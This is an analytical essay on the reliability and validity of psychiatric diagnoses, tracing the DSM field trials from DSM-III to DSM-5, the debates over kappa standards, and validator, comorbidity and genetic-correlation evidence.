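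Spitzer went on without him. Psychiatrists were using "borderline" for at least two ideas, one close to schizophrenia and the other an unstable personality organisation, so he separated them into two disorders. He then sent a questionnaire to 4,000 members of the association and received ratings of 808 patients and 808 controls. From these he concluded that criteria could identify both disorders and tell them apart. He also asked John Gunderson, a specialist in borderline patients, for descriptions of six to ten brief psychotic episodes, including how long each lasted.

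Decker uses this history to answer, convincingly, the charge that the task force arrived at its diagnoses by political bargaining. Spitzer took great trouble over the details. However, the survey could only show which features psychiatrists associated with patients they already considered borderline. It was a good way to record what the profession meant by the word, but it could not show whether the profession was right to group these patients together.

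The DSM-III committee could not agree on how to define schizoaffective disorder, a mixture of schizophrenic and mood symptoms, or where to classify it. The 1977 draft placed it under schizophrenia, with two subtypes and criteria for each. By January 1978 it had its own category, with one list of criteria and nine subtypes. After months of further memos and meetings, the members still disagreed. They kept the disorder in the manual because clinicians needed a diagnosis for patients who fitted neither schizophrenia nor a mood disorder. Its entry took up three-quarters of a page and called for more research but, despite Spitzer's promise, gave no criteria. Later editions included criteria, and DSM-5 made them more specific than those in DSM-IV, in the hope that clinicians would agree more and use the diagnosis less.

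## Did the criteria make clinicians agree more?

Many psychiatrists and psychologists soon believed that the criteria had made clinicians agree more. Klerman wrote in 1984 that "in principle, the reliability problem has been solved". Kirk and Kutchins, who collected such statements, found that even critics of DSM-III accepted that agreement had greatly improved. When the American Psychiatric Association began to revise the manual in the 1980s, it announced no plans to test agreement again, and nobody suggested that it should.

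This confidence came from field trials that the manual's developers organised before publication. Researchers have since run larger and stricter trials, with much less encouraging results.

### From the DSM-III trials to DSM-5

DSM-III's developers asked clinicians around the United States to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently and send in the results. *DSM-III field trials* (Spitzer, Forman and Nee, 1979) reported the first phase of the trials, which covered 281 adult patients. The new manual put clinical syndromes such as schizophrenia and depression on Axis I, and personality disorders and specific developmental disorders on Axis II. When both clinicians judged the same interview, kappa was 0.78 for Axis I and 0.61 for Axis II. When they interviewed the patient separately, it was 0.66 and 0.54.

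All four figures are above 0.52, the mean of the six older studies that Spitzer and Fleiss had re-analysed in 1974. Spitzer and his co-authors wrote that the improvement "may be due to" changes in the classification, the separation of the two axes, the systematic descriptions of disorders, and the diagnostic criteria. The trial could not separate the effect of the criteria from those of the other three possible causes. The manual's introduction made a stronger claim, that it had achieved "far greater reliability" than DSM-II.

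In 1992 Janet Williams, Spitzer and others published a much more controlled study of DSM-III-R, the 1987 revision. According to Kirk and Kutchins, the researchers chose experienced professionals at six American sites and one German one, and taught them to use a structured interview written for the manual. The training included a two-day session, site visits and monthly conference calls. Interviewers also taped practice interviews and sent them to the project's headquarters for comment. Pairs of these interviewers then saw 592 people.

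Among the 390 psychiatric patients, kappas for the different diagnoses ranged from 0.40 to 0.86, with a weighted average of 0.61. Among the 202 people who were not psychiatric patients, they ranged from 0.19 to 0.59 and averaged 0.37. The second average is lower partly because any given disorder is rarer among people who aren't in treatment, which by itself lowers kappa. The patients' average is harder to explain, because it is lower than the 0.66 that DSM-III's volunteers had reported for separate interviews, even though the interviewers in 1992 had far more training and a script.

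The DSM-5 trials of 2010 and 2011 went back to ordinary clinical interviews. They enrolled 2,246 patients, including children, at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013), clinicians at each site screened consecutive patients who came in for routine visits, and a research coordinator grouped eligible patients by existing diagnosis or symptoms. Two other clinicians, who did not know the earlier diagnosis, then saw the patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. More than 86% of patients had both interviews. The 279 clinicians came from various mental health professions and had received about as much training as clinicians could expect after the manual's publication. They interviewed in their usual way and then filled in a computerised checklist of the criteria.

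The researchers also took more care over sample size than their predecessors. If 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder, a random sample must include about 560 patients to contain the 28 cases needed for a reasonably precise kappa. No site could manage that, so the researchers sampled more patients with the rarer disorders and corrected for this in the calculations.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports usable kappa estimates for 23 diagnoses. Fourteen were at least 0.40, six were between 0.20 and 0.39, and three were below 0.20. Post-traumatic stress disorder did well, at 0.67, and schizophrenia reached 0.46. But major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, scored 0.28, and generalised anxiety disorder scored 0.20. A proposed new diagnosis for patients with a mixture of milder anxiety and depression scored almost zero among adults,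 meaning that two clinicians agreed on it about as often as expected by chance.

| Study | Design | Sample | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-III, phase one | Joint interviews | 281 adults across both designs | Axis I 0.78, Axis II 0.61 |
| DSM-III, phase one | Separate interviews | As above | Axis I 0.66, Axis II 0.54 |
| Williams and colleagues, 1992 | Separate structured interviews, intensive training | 390 patients | 0.61 (weighted mean) |
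| Williams and colleagues, 1992 | As above | 202 non-patients | 0.37 (mean) |
| DSM-5 | Separate ordinary interviews, brief training | 2,246 patients enrolled at 11 sites | PTSD 0.67, bipolar I 0.56, schizophrenia 0.46, major depression 0.28, generalised anxiety 0.20 |

Some of the DSM-5 averages are poor guides to reliability at any one site, because the sites differed so much. For bipolar I disorder, the form of manic-depressive illness with full manic episodes, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. Sampling error can't explain gaps this wide, and clinicians at every site used the same criteria.

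Agreement on depression, by contrast, was mediocre at best everywhere. The four adult sites that tested it had kappas of 0.13, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.42. The base rate doesn't explain this. In Houston, where the same clinicians saw the same sample of patients for both disorders, major depression and PTSD were about equally common, affecting an estimated 36% and 42% of the clinic's patients. Yet kappa was 0.25 for depression and 0.69 for PTSD. These figures imply that when one clinician diagnosed PTSD, the other did too about 82% of the time. For depression, the figure was about 52%, compared with the 36% expected by chance.

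### Kirk and Kutchins's objections

In 1994, long before the DSM-5 results, Kirk and Kutchins argued that the DSM-III trials had never supported the developers' claims. One of their objections was that the trials measured agreement on broad classes of disorder rather than on specific diagnoses. If one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder, they counted as being in perfect agreement because both had chosen a personality disorder, even though the two diagnoses describe very different people.

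Many of the kappas also came from a handful of patients. For Axis I disorders in children, phase one had 13 kappas, six of which were a perfect 1.0. Of those six, three came from a single patient each, one came from two patients, and two came from four patients each. Among adults, only three categories seem to have included 25 or more cases: all affective disorders (kappa 0.59), the subgroup of major affective disorders (0.65), and all personality disorders taken together (0.54).

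Both criticisms are accurate, but they don't account for all of the improvement, because the older studies used broad categories too. Agreement on the affective disorders as a group rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the 1974 re-analysis to 0.59 in the DSM-III trial, for a similar group with a reasonable number of cases.

It is unclear whether DSM-III was responsible. The clinicians in its trials were volunteers who picked their own patients, and they may well have picked patients who fit the manual. They also picked their partners. Two colleagues in the same hospital often share a teacher or a way of thinking, so they might have agreed fairly well using DSM-II. This could explain an odd result that Kirk and Kutchins point out. The developers also had clinicians diagnose patients from written case summaries, and the kappas were lower than in the live interviews, even though reading the same facts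 should have made agreement easier.

The most serious objection is that no study compared DSM-III directly with an earlier edition. The developers could have tested whether the checklists helped by giving half of the clinicians the old manual and half the new one, and having both groups diagnose similar patients. Instead, they compared their results with studies from the 1950s and 1960s, which had used different patients and categories. Kirk and Kutchins note that the developers did not cite the older results they claimed to have surpassed.

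However, Kirk and Kutchins made a similar comparison themselves. They set the 1992 results beside the pre-1980 ones, found them "not all that different", and concluded that agreement had improved very little in three decades. If the patients and methods differed too much to show that agreement rose, they also differed too much to show that it stayed the same. The DSM-5 trials addressed several of their complaints by testing specific diagnoses, using larger samples and not letting clinicians choose their patients, and agreement on many diagnoses was lower than in 1979. This suggests that the original figures overstated DSM-III's reliability, but we still don't know how DSM-II would have done under the same conditions.

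### How much agreement is enough?

Kirk and Kutchins also complained that the developers described reliability differently depending on their purpose. In 1974, Spitzer and Fleiss had described kappas averaging 0.52 in uniformly negative terms. In 1980, the appendix to DSM-III called the reliability of most classes "quite good". Kirk and Kutchins suggest that "uneven, but promising" would have been more accurate, which seems right. Other researchers were just as generous. *Reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-III-R* (Segal, Hersen and Van Hasselt, 1994), published the same year as the critique, reviewed research on the interview that Williams's group had used and concluded that the interview gave "highly reliable" diagnoses for most disorders.

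The argument over how to describe kappa values resumed in 2012, this time with Spitzer as the critic. That January, before the DSM-5 results were out, the statistician Helena Kraemer and four colleagues published a commentary on how much agreement to expect. They wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". A realistic goal was 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They did not want psychiatry held to higher standards than the rest of medicine, and they cited three studies of how well doctors agree on physical examinations. The kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for detecting anaemia by looking at the lining of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

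Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that these were poor models. The skin infection researchers had themselves called their result "poor". A low kappa in another branch of medicine shows that doctors there also disagree, which is no reason for psychiatrists to be content with their own. By the usual standard, which Fleiss had set out in a statistics textbook, any kappa below 0.4 was poor. Spitzer's group also cited the overall kappa of 0.66 from separate interviews in the DSM-III trial. If clinicians could reach that in ordinary settings more than 30 years earlier, they argued, any DSM-5 result below 0.6 was "a cause for concern". This was generous to their own trial, because by their own account they had originally counted only kappas above 0.7 as good agreement.

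Kraemer's group replied that the old trial could not serve as a benchmark. Its organisers had let clinicians choose which patients to evaluate, and had trusted them to report every result and not to influence the other member of their pair. Selection and a lack of blinding both tend to raise kappa. The group also argued that an overall kappa has no clear meaning when the kappas for individual diagnoses differ so much. They thought that kappas in the disputed range of 0.2 to 0.4 might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a small amount of random error can obscure a weak signal.

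Kraemer's group had the better argument about whether the trials can be compared. Spitzer's 0.66 came from selected patients, broad classes and mostly small samples, so it does not establish what ordinary clinicians can achieve with specific diagnoses. But the defence of low kappas does not cover the most important diagnoses, which were not rare in the DSM-5 trials. Between 19% and 37% of patients at the adult sites had major depression, and 20% had generalised anxiety disorder at the one site that tested it.

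The labels changed again when the results appeared in January 2013. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* called kappas from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" and those starting at 0.40 "good". Depression's kappa of 0.28 was therefore poor by Fleiss's standard, acceptable by the commentary's and questionable in the published report.

How much agreement a diagnosis needs depends on what follows from it, so no fixed scale can settle whether agreement is high enough. A kappa of 0.28 may do little harm if the diagnosis only leads to a second appointment, but it is too low if the diagnosis decides whether a patient takes an antidepressant for a year or joins a drug trial.

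### What the design does to the number

The DSM-III trial gives a rough idea of how much agreement depends on the study design. On Axis I, kappa was 0.78 when clinicians judged the same interview and 0.66 when they held separate ones, although the criteria were the same. The two designs used different patients, so the interviews may not explain the whole gap, but one would expect more agreement in a joint interview. If the interviewer forgets to ask about guilt, for example, neither clinician learns about it, and they agree.

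Studies that use recordings have the same advantage. Researchers testing the reliability of DSM-IV often had two clinicians watch the same videotaped interview. The DSM-IV trials also used carefully selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured research interviews, so the DSM-5 researchers expected lower reliability in their own trials. In a single sample of patients, Chmielewski and colleagues (2015) found much better agreement when the second clinician worked from an audio recording of the first interview than when the second clinician conducted a new one.

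Having two clinicians rate the same recorded interview tests whether they apply the criteria alike to the same evidence, which is the part of the problem that written criteria were meant to solve. Having each clinician interview the patient separately also tests whether they obtain the same evidence. Kappa from separate interviews can therefore be low even when the criteria are well written, and a high kappa from a recording does not show that patients can expect the same diagnosis from two doctors.

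The criteria for depression did not change between DSM-IV and DSM-5. The researchers could also score generalised anxiety disorder by both the old and the proposed criteria, and agreement differed little between the two. New wording therefore cannot explain why clinicians agreed so little on these two diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* instead uses them to gauge the effect of the new study design.

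The same paper suggests how some of the disagreements could have arisen. In Houston, only a minority of patients had just one of four common disorders. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, drinks heavily, worries constantly and feels hopeless. One clinician works through the manual and diagnoses PTSD, alcohol use disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. Another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms and diagnoses only that. They agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three disorders. If this happens often, PTSD will have a high kappa and the others will have low ones.

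DSM-III left clinicians less room for this kind of disagreement because its hierarchy ruled out a separate diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder in a patient with major depression. Later editions removed much of the hierarchy, which gave clinicians more diagnoses to disagree about. Some of the drop in agreement between 1979 and 2013 may be due to this change rather than to clinicians becoming worse at recognising depression.

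Structured interviews address the problem by making both clinicians ask about the same disorders. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) reports that Weiyi Xie of McMaster University, Laura Duncan and colleagues pooled 46 studies, with 8,146 participants in total, in which people went through such an interview more than once. The average kappa was 0.69, about the same as for PTSD in the DSM-5 trials and far above the figures for depression and anxiety.

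The university presented the finding as a disappointment, and *Gold standard mental health diagnostic interviews not as reliable as previously believed* (Ward, 2026) described the interviews as only moderately consistent. Favorable and disappointed readings are both fair, since the average of 0.69 is good compared with many results from ordinary interviews but modest for a method that researchers use to check other methods. About 93% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so a researcher who uses one of these interviews may not reach 0.69 with their own patients.

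Differences in interviewing don't explain all of the disagreement, because clinicians also disagree when they have identical information. In a 2025 study, Boberg and colleagues gave 1,038 doctors who worked in adult psychiatry in 19 countries in Europe and South America one or two of nine written cases. The doctors chose a diagnosis for each case from a list of 30 in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's manual, which also uses written criteria. Agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but can handle many raters who have each seen only some of the cases. Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

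Experience made little difference. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for psychiatrists in training, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Which case the doctors were diagnosing mattered far more. Each case fitted the ICD-10 criteria for a particular disorder, and 94% of doctors gave the expected diagnosis for bipolar disorder, 92% for obsessive-compulsive disorder and 88% for depression. Only 37%, 43% and 54% did so for the three cases of schizophrenia. Doctors often diagnosed these patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder instead.

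The result for depression contrasts sharply with the 0.28 in the DSM-5 trials. The two numbers measure different things, and one simplified written case cannot represent the patients in a real clinic. Still, the result suggests that doctors share a fairly clear idea of depression when someone else has collected the facts and left out the complications. Their disagreement about real patients probably has more to do with what they ask and with overlapping disorders. The problem seems different for schizophrenia. Doctors disagreed about it even when they read the same case description, so better questions would not have been enough.

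### How much of the gain belongs to the criteria?

A table in Boberg and colleagues lists kappas from four sources. One is a 1977 study by Helzer and others, who combined diagnostic criteria with a structured interview before DSM-III existed.

| | Six older studies, re-analysed in 1974 | Helzer and others, 1977 | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
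| Mania or bipolar I | 0.41 (all affective disorders) | 0.82 | 0.83 (all affective disorders) | 0.56 |
| Depression | Included above | 0.55 | Included above | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalised anxiety only) |

The DSM-III column shows the trials in a favourable light. It gives 0.83 for the affective disorders, but the phase-one figure that Kraemer's group cited was 0.59. Even so, the table gives some support to the view that combining explicit criteria with standard questions improved agreement. When Helzer's group used both, agreement on mania and anxiety was far above the older level, though agreement on schizophrenia hardly changed.

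The last column shows agreement when clinicians used the criteria with ordinary interviews. Agreement was lower for schizophrenia and anxiety than in the older studies, and lower for depression than it had been for the affective disorders as a group. The DSM-5 trials had a strict design, fine categories and patients with several disorders at once, all of which would make agreement harder under any manual, so we can't conclude that the criteria made it worse. But if the criteria alone had produced a large improvement, we would expect some of it to remain under these conditions for the most common diagnoses, and there is no sign of it for depression or generalised anxiety.

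In the small study of residents who rechecked their own patients against the ICD-10 criteria, the criteria changed few diagnoses. *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* reports that the residents' initial and criteria-based diagnoses matched most closely for schizophrenia and related disorders, with a kappa of 0.91, and least closely for personality disorders, at 0.58. These results also suggest that the criteria did little to make clinicians agree, because criteria that rarely change one clinician's diagnosis can't do much to bring two clinicians into agreement. But the residents had presumably learned psychiatry from books that already used such criteria, so the criteria may have shaped their first impressions too.

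The criteria also deserve some credit for the structured interviews, because nobody could have written standard questions for something as vague as DSM-II's "anxious over-concern". Segal, Hersen and colleagues (1993) credited both the criteria and the interviews with making diagnosis more reliable, and noted that the interview Williams's group used was developed directly from the DSM-III criteria. Most plausibly, the criteria made better agreement possible, and researchers achieved most of it by adding standard questions and training. Some of the apparent gain in 1979 was due to the trial's design and would have disappeared under stricter conditions. No study varied these factors separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

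Clinicians may also agree about a disorder more because they see it often than because of the manual. They agreed well about PTSD in the DSM-5 trials without a structured interview, but both sites that tested it included veterans' hospitals, and about half of the patients there already had the diagnosis.

The field trials could also have missed a benefit of the criteria. They paired clinicians who worked at the same site, whereas the most convincing evidence of a problem before 1980 was the disagreement between psychiatrists in New York and London. If written criteria made psychiatrists in the two cities agree more, a trial that compared New Yorkers only with each other would show no improvement. The 94% agreement on the bipolar case among doctors from 19 countries is consistent with such a change, since American and British psychiatrists had disagreed about whether some patients were schizophrenic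 or manic-depressive. But it is only one case, and the doctors still disagreed widely about schizophrenia.

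## What would show that a diagnosis is valid, and what have the tests found?

Ten years before DSM-III, two of the St. Louis psychiatrists, Robins and Guze, proposed a way to test diagnoses against evidence other than agreement between clinicians. Their paper *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970) applied the method to schizophrenia. Some patients with this diagnosis did well over the years and others did badly, and it was unclear whether they had mild and severe forms of one illness or two illnesses that looked alike.

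The method had five steps, which Kendell and Jablensky (2003) describe in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*:

1. Clinical description: record the patients' symptoms, their age, sex and similar facts, and what typically sets the illness off.
2. Laboratory studies: look for a distinguishing result in psychological tests, X-rays or post-mortem examinations.
3. Delimitation from other disorders: write exclusion rules that keep out patients who have something else.
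4. Follow-up: see the patients again later, and check whether they had similar outcomes and still fit the diagnosis.
5. Family study: find out whether close relatives have the same disorder more often than other people do.

Psychiatrists had no laboratory tests for these illnesses and still have none (Solomon, 2022, *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories*). Robins and Guze therefore relied on the other four steps, and their strongest evidence came from two family studies. Patients with a poor prognosis were much more likely to have close relatives with schizophrenia, while those with a good prognosis were more likely to have relatives with mood disorders. If the second group had mild schizophrenia, we would expect their relatives to have schizophrenia too, perhaps less often, but not an excess of mood disorders. Robins and Guze concluded that "good prognosis schizophrenia" was a different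 illness, and DSM-III later separated schizophrenia from a shorter illness called schizophreniform disorder.

The evidence did not fully fit the conclusion. Some patients in the poor-prognosis group did well, some in the good-prognosis group did badly, and each group had some relatives with the disorder expected in the other group's families. Robins and Guze thought this meant that the criteria needed refining, and they expected better criteria to produce more consistent results.

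### When the evidence conflicts

In 1980 the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, who later helped revise the DSM, expanded the list to eight kinds of evidence and called them "validators". His additions included response to treatment and whether patients kept the same diagnosis over time. He used the list to ask whether simple delusional disorder, in which a person has lasting delusions but few other signs of psychosis, was a mild form of schizophrenia.

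Kendler concluded that the "bulk of the evidence" favoured classing the two conditions as separate disorders. Solomon reports that they differed in age of onset, the patient's earlier personality, what triggered them and how much they impaired people. But the family studies found some overlap between them, and antipsychotic drugs worked for both.

That approach works when nearly all the evidence agrees, but by 1990 Kendler had found a case where the evidence conflicted. Schizotypal personality disorder is a lasting pattern of odd beliefs, odd behaviour and discomfort with other people. Family studies supported a narrower definition than the clinical symptoms did, so a committee had to choose which evidence to follow, and more data of the same kinds would not necessarily have helped. Kendler proposed that DSM committees settle such cases by openly discussing their values, though he didn't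 explain how.

Schizophrenia itself presents a similar choice between definitions. According to Kendell and Jablensky, the DSM-IV definition is particularly good at predicting how patients will fare, while a much broader definition, covering a "spectrum" of related conditions, is better for picking out something heritable. But some of the DSM-IV definition's predictive success is built into its criteria, which require a fairly long illness, and people who have been ill for a long time are more likely to stay ill.

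Reporting the results for each validator separately is more informative than counting how many support a diagnosis. A count hides which validators the diagnosis failed, and Kendler warned in 1980 that they were not equally important. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know about treatment response, and a high score based on family history and age of onset won't help. A count is still better than a forced yes or no. In *The Bind of the Binary* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ronald Pies, a psychiatrist and former editor of the publication, suggests that a diagnosis supported by eight of the 11 validators now used for the DSM could reasonably count as "mostly valid".

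### A natural boundary or a known mechanism

Robert Kendell, who had led the videotape study of American and British psychiatrists, and his co-author Assen Jablensky thought the St. Louis method had a deeper flaw. Robins and Guze had asked whether two groups of patients had one illness or two, but had not considered that the conditions might merge into each other with no boundary. If they did, the untidy results of 1970 could have been correct, and refining the criteria would not have removed them.

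Family studies can't rule out the possibility that a diagnosis draws an arbitrary line across a continuum. Robins and Guze believed that finding the same disorder among close relatives "strongly indicates" a valid entity. But tallness also runs in families, even though tall people are not a separate kind of person and any cutoff for tallness is arbitrary. A disorder could likewise be strongly heritable without being a distinct entity.

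Kendell and Jablensky therefore proposed a stricter test. Suppose researchers recruit everyone with psychotic or severe mood symptoms and place each patient on a scale from typical mania to typical schizophrenia. If these are two distinct syndromes, most patients will fall towards the ends, with relatively few in the middle, which Kendell and Jablensky call a "zone of rarity". If the middle is as crowded as the ends, the line dividing the two diagnoses is a convention.

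A category can be valid even if a few cases fall in the middle. Some people with Down's syndrome have only part of the extra chromosome, or have it in only some of their cells, but they are uncommon enough that nobody doubts the category. Researchers can also look for a boundary in outcomes. A sudden worsening in patients' prospects at some point along the scale suggests a real division, whereas a steady decline does not.

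A diagnosis could also be valid if doctors define it by an underlying abnormality that differs clearly from those of similar conditions. Huntington's disease qualifies because a person either has the abnormal gene or doesn't. Doctors don't need to know the whole cause. For example, pathologists could recognise the brain damage in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease before anyone suspected that abnormal proteins produced it.

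By 2003, researchers had tried several times to find zones of rarity between related psychiatric syndromes, or between major depression and normality, and had mostly failed. Surveys also showed that small changes to the definition of depression could greatly change how many people met it, as one would expect if many people are close to the threshold. Kendell and Jablensky concluded that most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, could not yet be called valid.

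"Yet" matters because they also thought that researchers had rarely done the right kind of study. A few results did suggest boundaries. At least one statistical analysis had separated schizophrenia from other syndromes, and others had found distinct clusters that corresponded to mania, depression and acute schizophrenia. By 2003, most attempts to find boundaries had failed, but this did not show that none exist.

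Kendell and Jablensky argued against abandoning diagnoses that lack a natural boundary, because these can still have utility. A diagnosis has utility, in their sense, if it provides non-trivial information about a patient's prospects, likely response to treatment, or biological and social circumstances. In their scheme, a diagnosis is either valid or not in every setting, while its utility comes in degrees and depends on the user. For example, a psychiatrist may find the concept of schizophrenia invaluable while a criminal lawyer has little use for it.

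Spitzer defined validity as usefulness in his 1974 paper with Fleiss. He also wrote of "clinical utility (validity)" and counted a diagnosis as valid if it gave useful information beyond its definition. Many diagnoses meet this standard but would fail the stricter test, and the DSM-5 committees in effect accepted that. *Mental health progress requires causal diagnostic nosology and scalable causal discovery* quotes the manual's statement that, until scientists know the mechanisms of disorders, clinical utility will be "the most important standard" for its criteria.

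Nassir Ghaemi, a psychiatrist, and Mark Ruffalo, a psychotherapist, object to settling for utility. In Psychiatric Times' *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, they point out that for much of the 20th century psychiatrists found it useful to regard homosexuality as a mental illness. The example shows that "useful" leaves open who benefits. It is a weaker objection to Kendell and Jablensky's narrower definition, under which a diagnosis is useful only if it gives true information about outcome and treatment.

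Others object that requiring a natural boundary sets the bar too high. In *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, published in Psychiatric Times, Pies and Ruffalo quote the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner's remark that discrete, separable entities are common in physics and chemistry but rare in biology. Kendell and Jablensky themselves acknowledge that elsewhere in medicine, no natural boundary separates high blood pressure from normal blood pressure, or diabetes from health, and doctors draw the line where it is practical.

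Their rule nevertheless sets a lower standard for high blood pressure than for depression. A disease defined by a bodily measurement has to differ clearly only from other diseases with similar symptoms, but a disorder defined by its symptoms also needs a gap between illness and normality. It is hard to see why the lack of such a gap should count against depression but not against high blood pressure. The test is more persuasive for comparing neighbouring disorders. If no gap separates depression from anxiety, and the two have the same causes and treatments, psychiatrists have little reason to classify them as different illnesses.

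### Symptoms, overlap and treatment

Much of the evidence since 1980 suggests that many neighbouring disorders are not very distinct. In 2002, David Kupfer, Michael First and Darrel Regier edited a research agenda for what became DSM-5. Jussi Valtonen and Jani Kajanoja quote their assessment of the existing manual in *Will Denial Make DSM’s Validity Problem Go Away?* (Psychiatric Times, 2024). In the 30 years since the first operational criteria, nobody had found a laboratory marker specific to any of the syndromes. Patients very often had several disorders at once, and many diagnoses changed within a short time. These are poor results on most of the St. Louis tests, reported by people who were working to improve the manual and had no obvious reason to disparage it.

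Patients with the same diagnosis can also have very different symptoms, as Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found for depression. According to *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his colleagues pointed out in 1990 that two patients could both meet the criteria for schizotypal personality disorder without having any criterion in common.

This variety doesn't rule out a single illness, since influenza symptoms also vary between patients, but it weakens the first validator, clinical description. If nearly every patient has a different set of symptoms, the symptoms do little to show that the patients have the same illness, and the case for a single illness depends more on the other validators.

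Patients with more than one diagnosis raise a similar problem. If two disorders are unrelated, only a few people should have both by chance. But psychiatrists often find such combinations, which they call comorbidity. *Psychiatric comorbidity* describes two possible explanations. One disorder may cause the other, as when months of constant worry make a person depressed. Or the DSM may divide a single condition into two diagnoses. Frances's group raised this second possibility in 1990, suggesting that DSM definitions had "split apart" some complex syndromes.

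Depression and generalised anxiety disorder show how this could happen. Both symptom lists include poor sleep, fatigue and poor concentration. A patient with these three needs only low mood and a loss of interest to reach the five symptoms required for depression. The same three are enough for generalised anxiety disorder if the patient has worried excessively for at least six months. These symptoms therefore count towards both diagnoses, and some of the overlap between the disorders comes from how the committees wrote the lists.

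Shared wording can't fully explain the overlap between depression and generalised anxiety, because low mood and worry are different experiences that often occur in the same people. *Psychiatric comorbidity* reports that when researchers map patients by their combinations of symptoms, those with depression and those with generalised anxiety form a continuous group. Kendell and Jablensky thought that finding many patients between the two would count against separate diagnoses.

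Patients' responses to treatment could in theory distinguish the disorders. If one drug helped only depressed patients and another only anxious ones, the distinction would matter even if their symptoms overlapped. But Kupfer and his co-editors found that "lack of treatment specificity is the rule rather than the exception."

A shared treatment is weak evidence that two disorders are the same, since one antibiotic can cure both pneumonia and a bladder infection. But it does mean that treatment response gives little support for separating them. It also makes the diagnosis less useful in the clinic, because patients mainly want a diagnosis so that their doctor knows what to prescribe.

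### What genetic studies add

Robins and Guze could only count the relatives who had a disorder. Geneticists can now compare the DNA of large numbers of people with and without each diagnosis and estimate how far the same variants raise the risk of different disorders. They express this overlap as a genetic correlation. A value of 1 means the genetic influences on two disorders coincide completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means variants that raise the risk of one tend to lower the risk of the other.

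*Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* gives these correlations for 11 disorders. They averaged 0.29 and ranged from −0.11, between obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, to 0.90, between anxiety and major depression.

An average of 0.29 is too high for 11 unrelated diseases and far too low for a single one. The researchers also tried to explain all the correlations with one general liability to mental disorder. This model scored 0.82 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* describes a model that fits much better, at 0.97, for a slightly different set of 13 disorders. It has five groups:

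- compulsive disorders
- schizophrenia and bipolar disorder
- neurodevelopmental disorders
- "internalising" disorders, such as depression and anxiety
- substance use disorders

A model with five groups has more flexibility to fit the data than a model with one, so a somewhat better fit is expected. Still, the result suggests that the manual's broad divisions reflect real differences in inherited risk, while many of its finer distinctions may not. The distinction between depression and anxiety looks especially doubtful. Their genetic correlation of 0.90 is consistent with the studies of symptoms and with Kendell and Jablensky's 2003 judgement, based on older research, that generalised anxiety disorder and major depression had very similar genetic bases.

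The grouping of schizophrenia with bipolar disorder poses a problem for Robins and Guze, who treated mood disorders among some patients' relatives as evidence that those patients had a separate illness. If the two disorders share much of their inherited risk, we would expect mood disorders in some families of people with schizophrenia, and the division Robins and Guze drew in 1970 looks less sharp.

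*Translating Molecular Psychiatry*, a review, cites a combined analysis of eight disorders that found 109 places in the genome linked to more than one of them. At 11 of these, the same variant raised the risk of one disorder and lowered the risk of another. Two diagnoses can therefore share many genes without being the same condition.

Families show the same pattern. According to *Transdiagnostic prevention in youth mental health, Part I*, people with a close relative who has a psychiatric illness are more likely to develop one, but not necessarily the same one. People at high genetic risk of depression are also at higher risk of bipolar disorder and psychosis.

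Misdiagnosis can inflate genetic correlations, because they depend on the diagnoses that doctors gave or patients reported. If clinicians often confuse two disorders, some people with the first will end up in the genetic sample for the second, and the two will look more alike than they are. Clinicians agreed poorly on both depression and generalised anxiety in the DSM-5 trials, so confusion may have inflated the correlation between them. But confusion is unlikely to account for all of a correlation as high as 0.90, because studies of symptoms also suggest that the two disorders are closely related.

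### Does the manual have a validity problem?

These findings became the subject of a public argument in 2024, when Kajanoja and Valtonen examined how health organisations' websites present depression in *A Descriptive Diagnosis or a Causal Explanation?* (2024). They were concerned about a circular argument that many people accept without noticing. A doctor diagnoses depression because a patient is sad, tired and sleepless, and then tells the patient that depression is causing those symptoms. Their later reply in Psychiatric Times, *Descriptive Labels Are Not Causes No Matter How Hard You Try*, compares this to saying that a headache explains the throbbing in one's head.

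Pies and Ruffalo answered them in a series of articles. In their closing argument, they accept that the DSM has serious problems, that clinicians agree poorly on many diagnoses, including major depression, and that the vast majority of diagnoses have no specific biological validator. But they defend the idea that a diagnosis can point to a real condition whose causes we don't yet know. Neurologists aren't accused of circular reasoning when they diagnose migraine from the patient's account, without a laboratory test.

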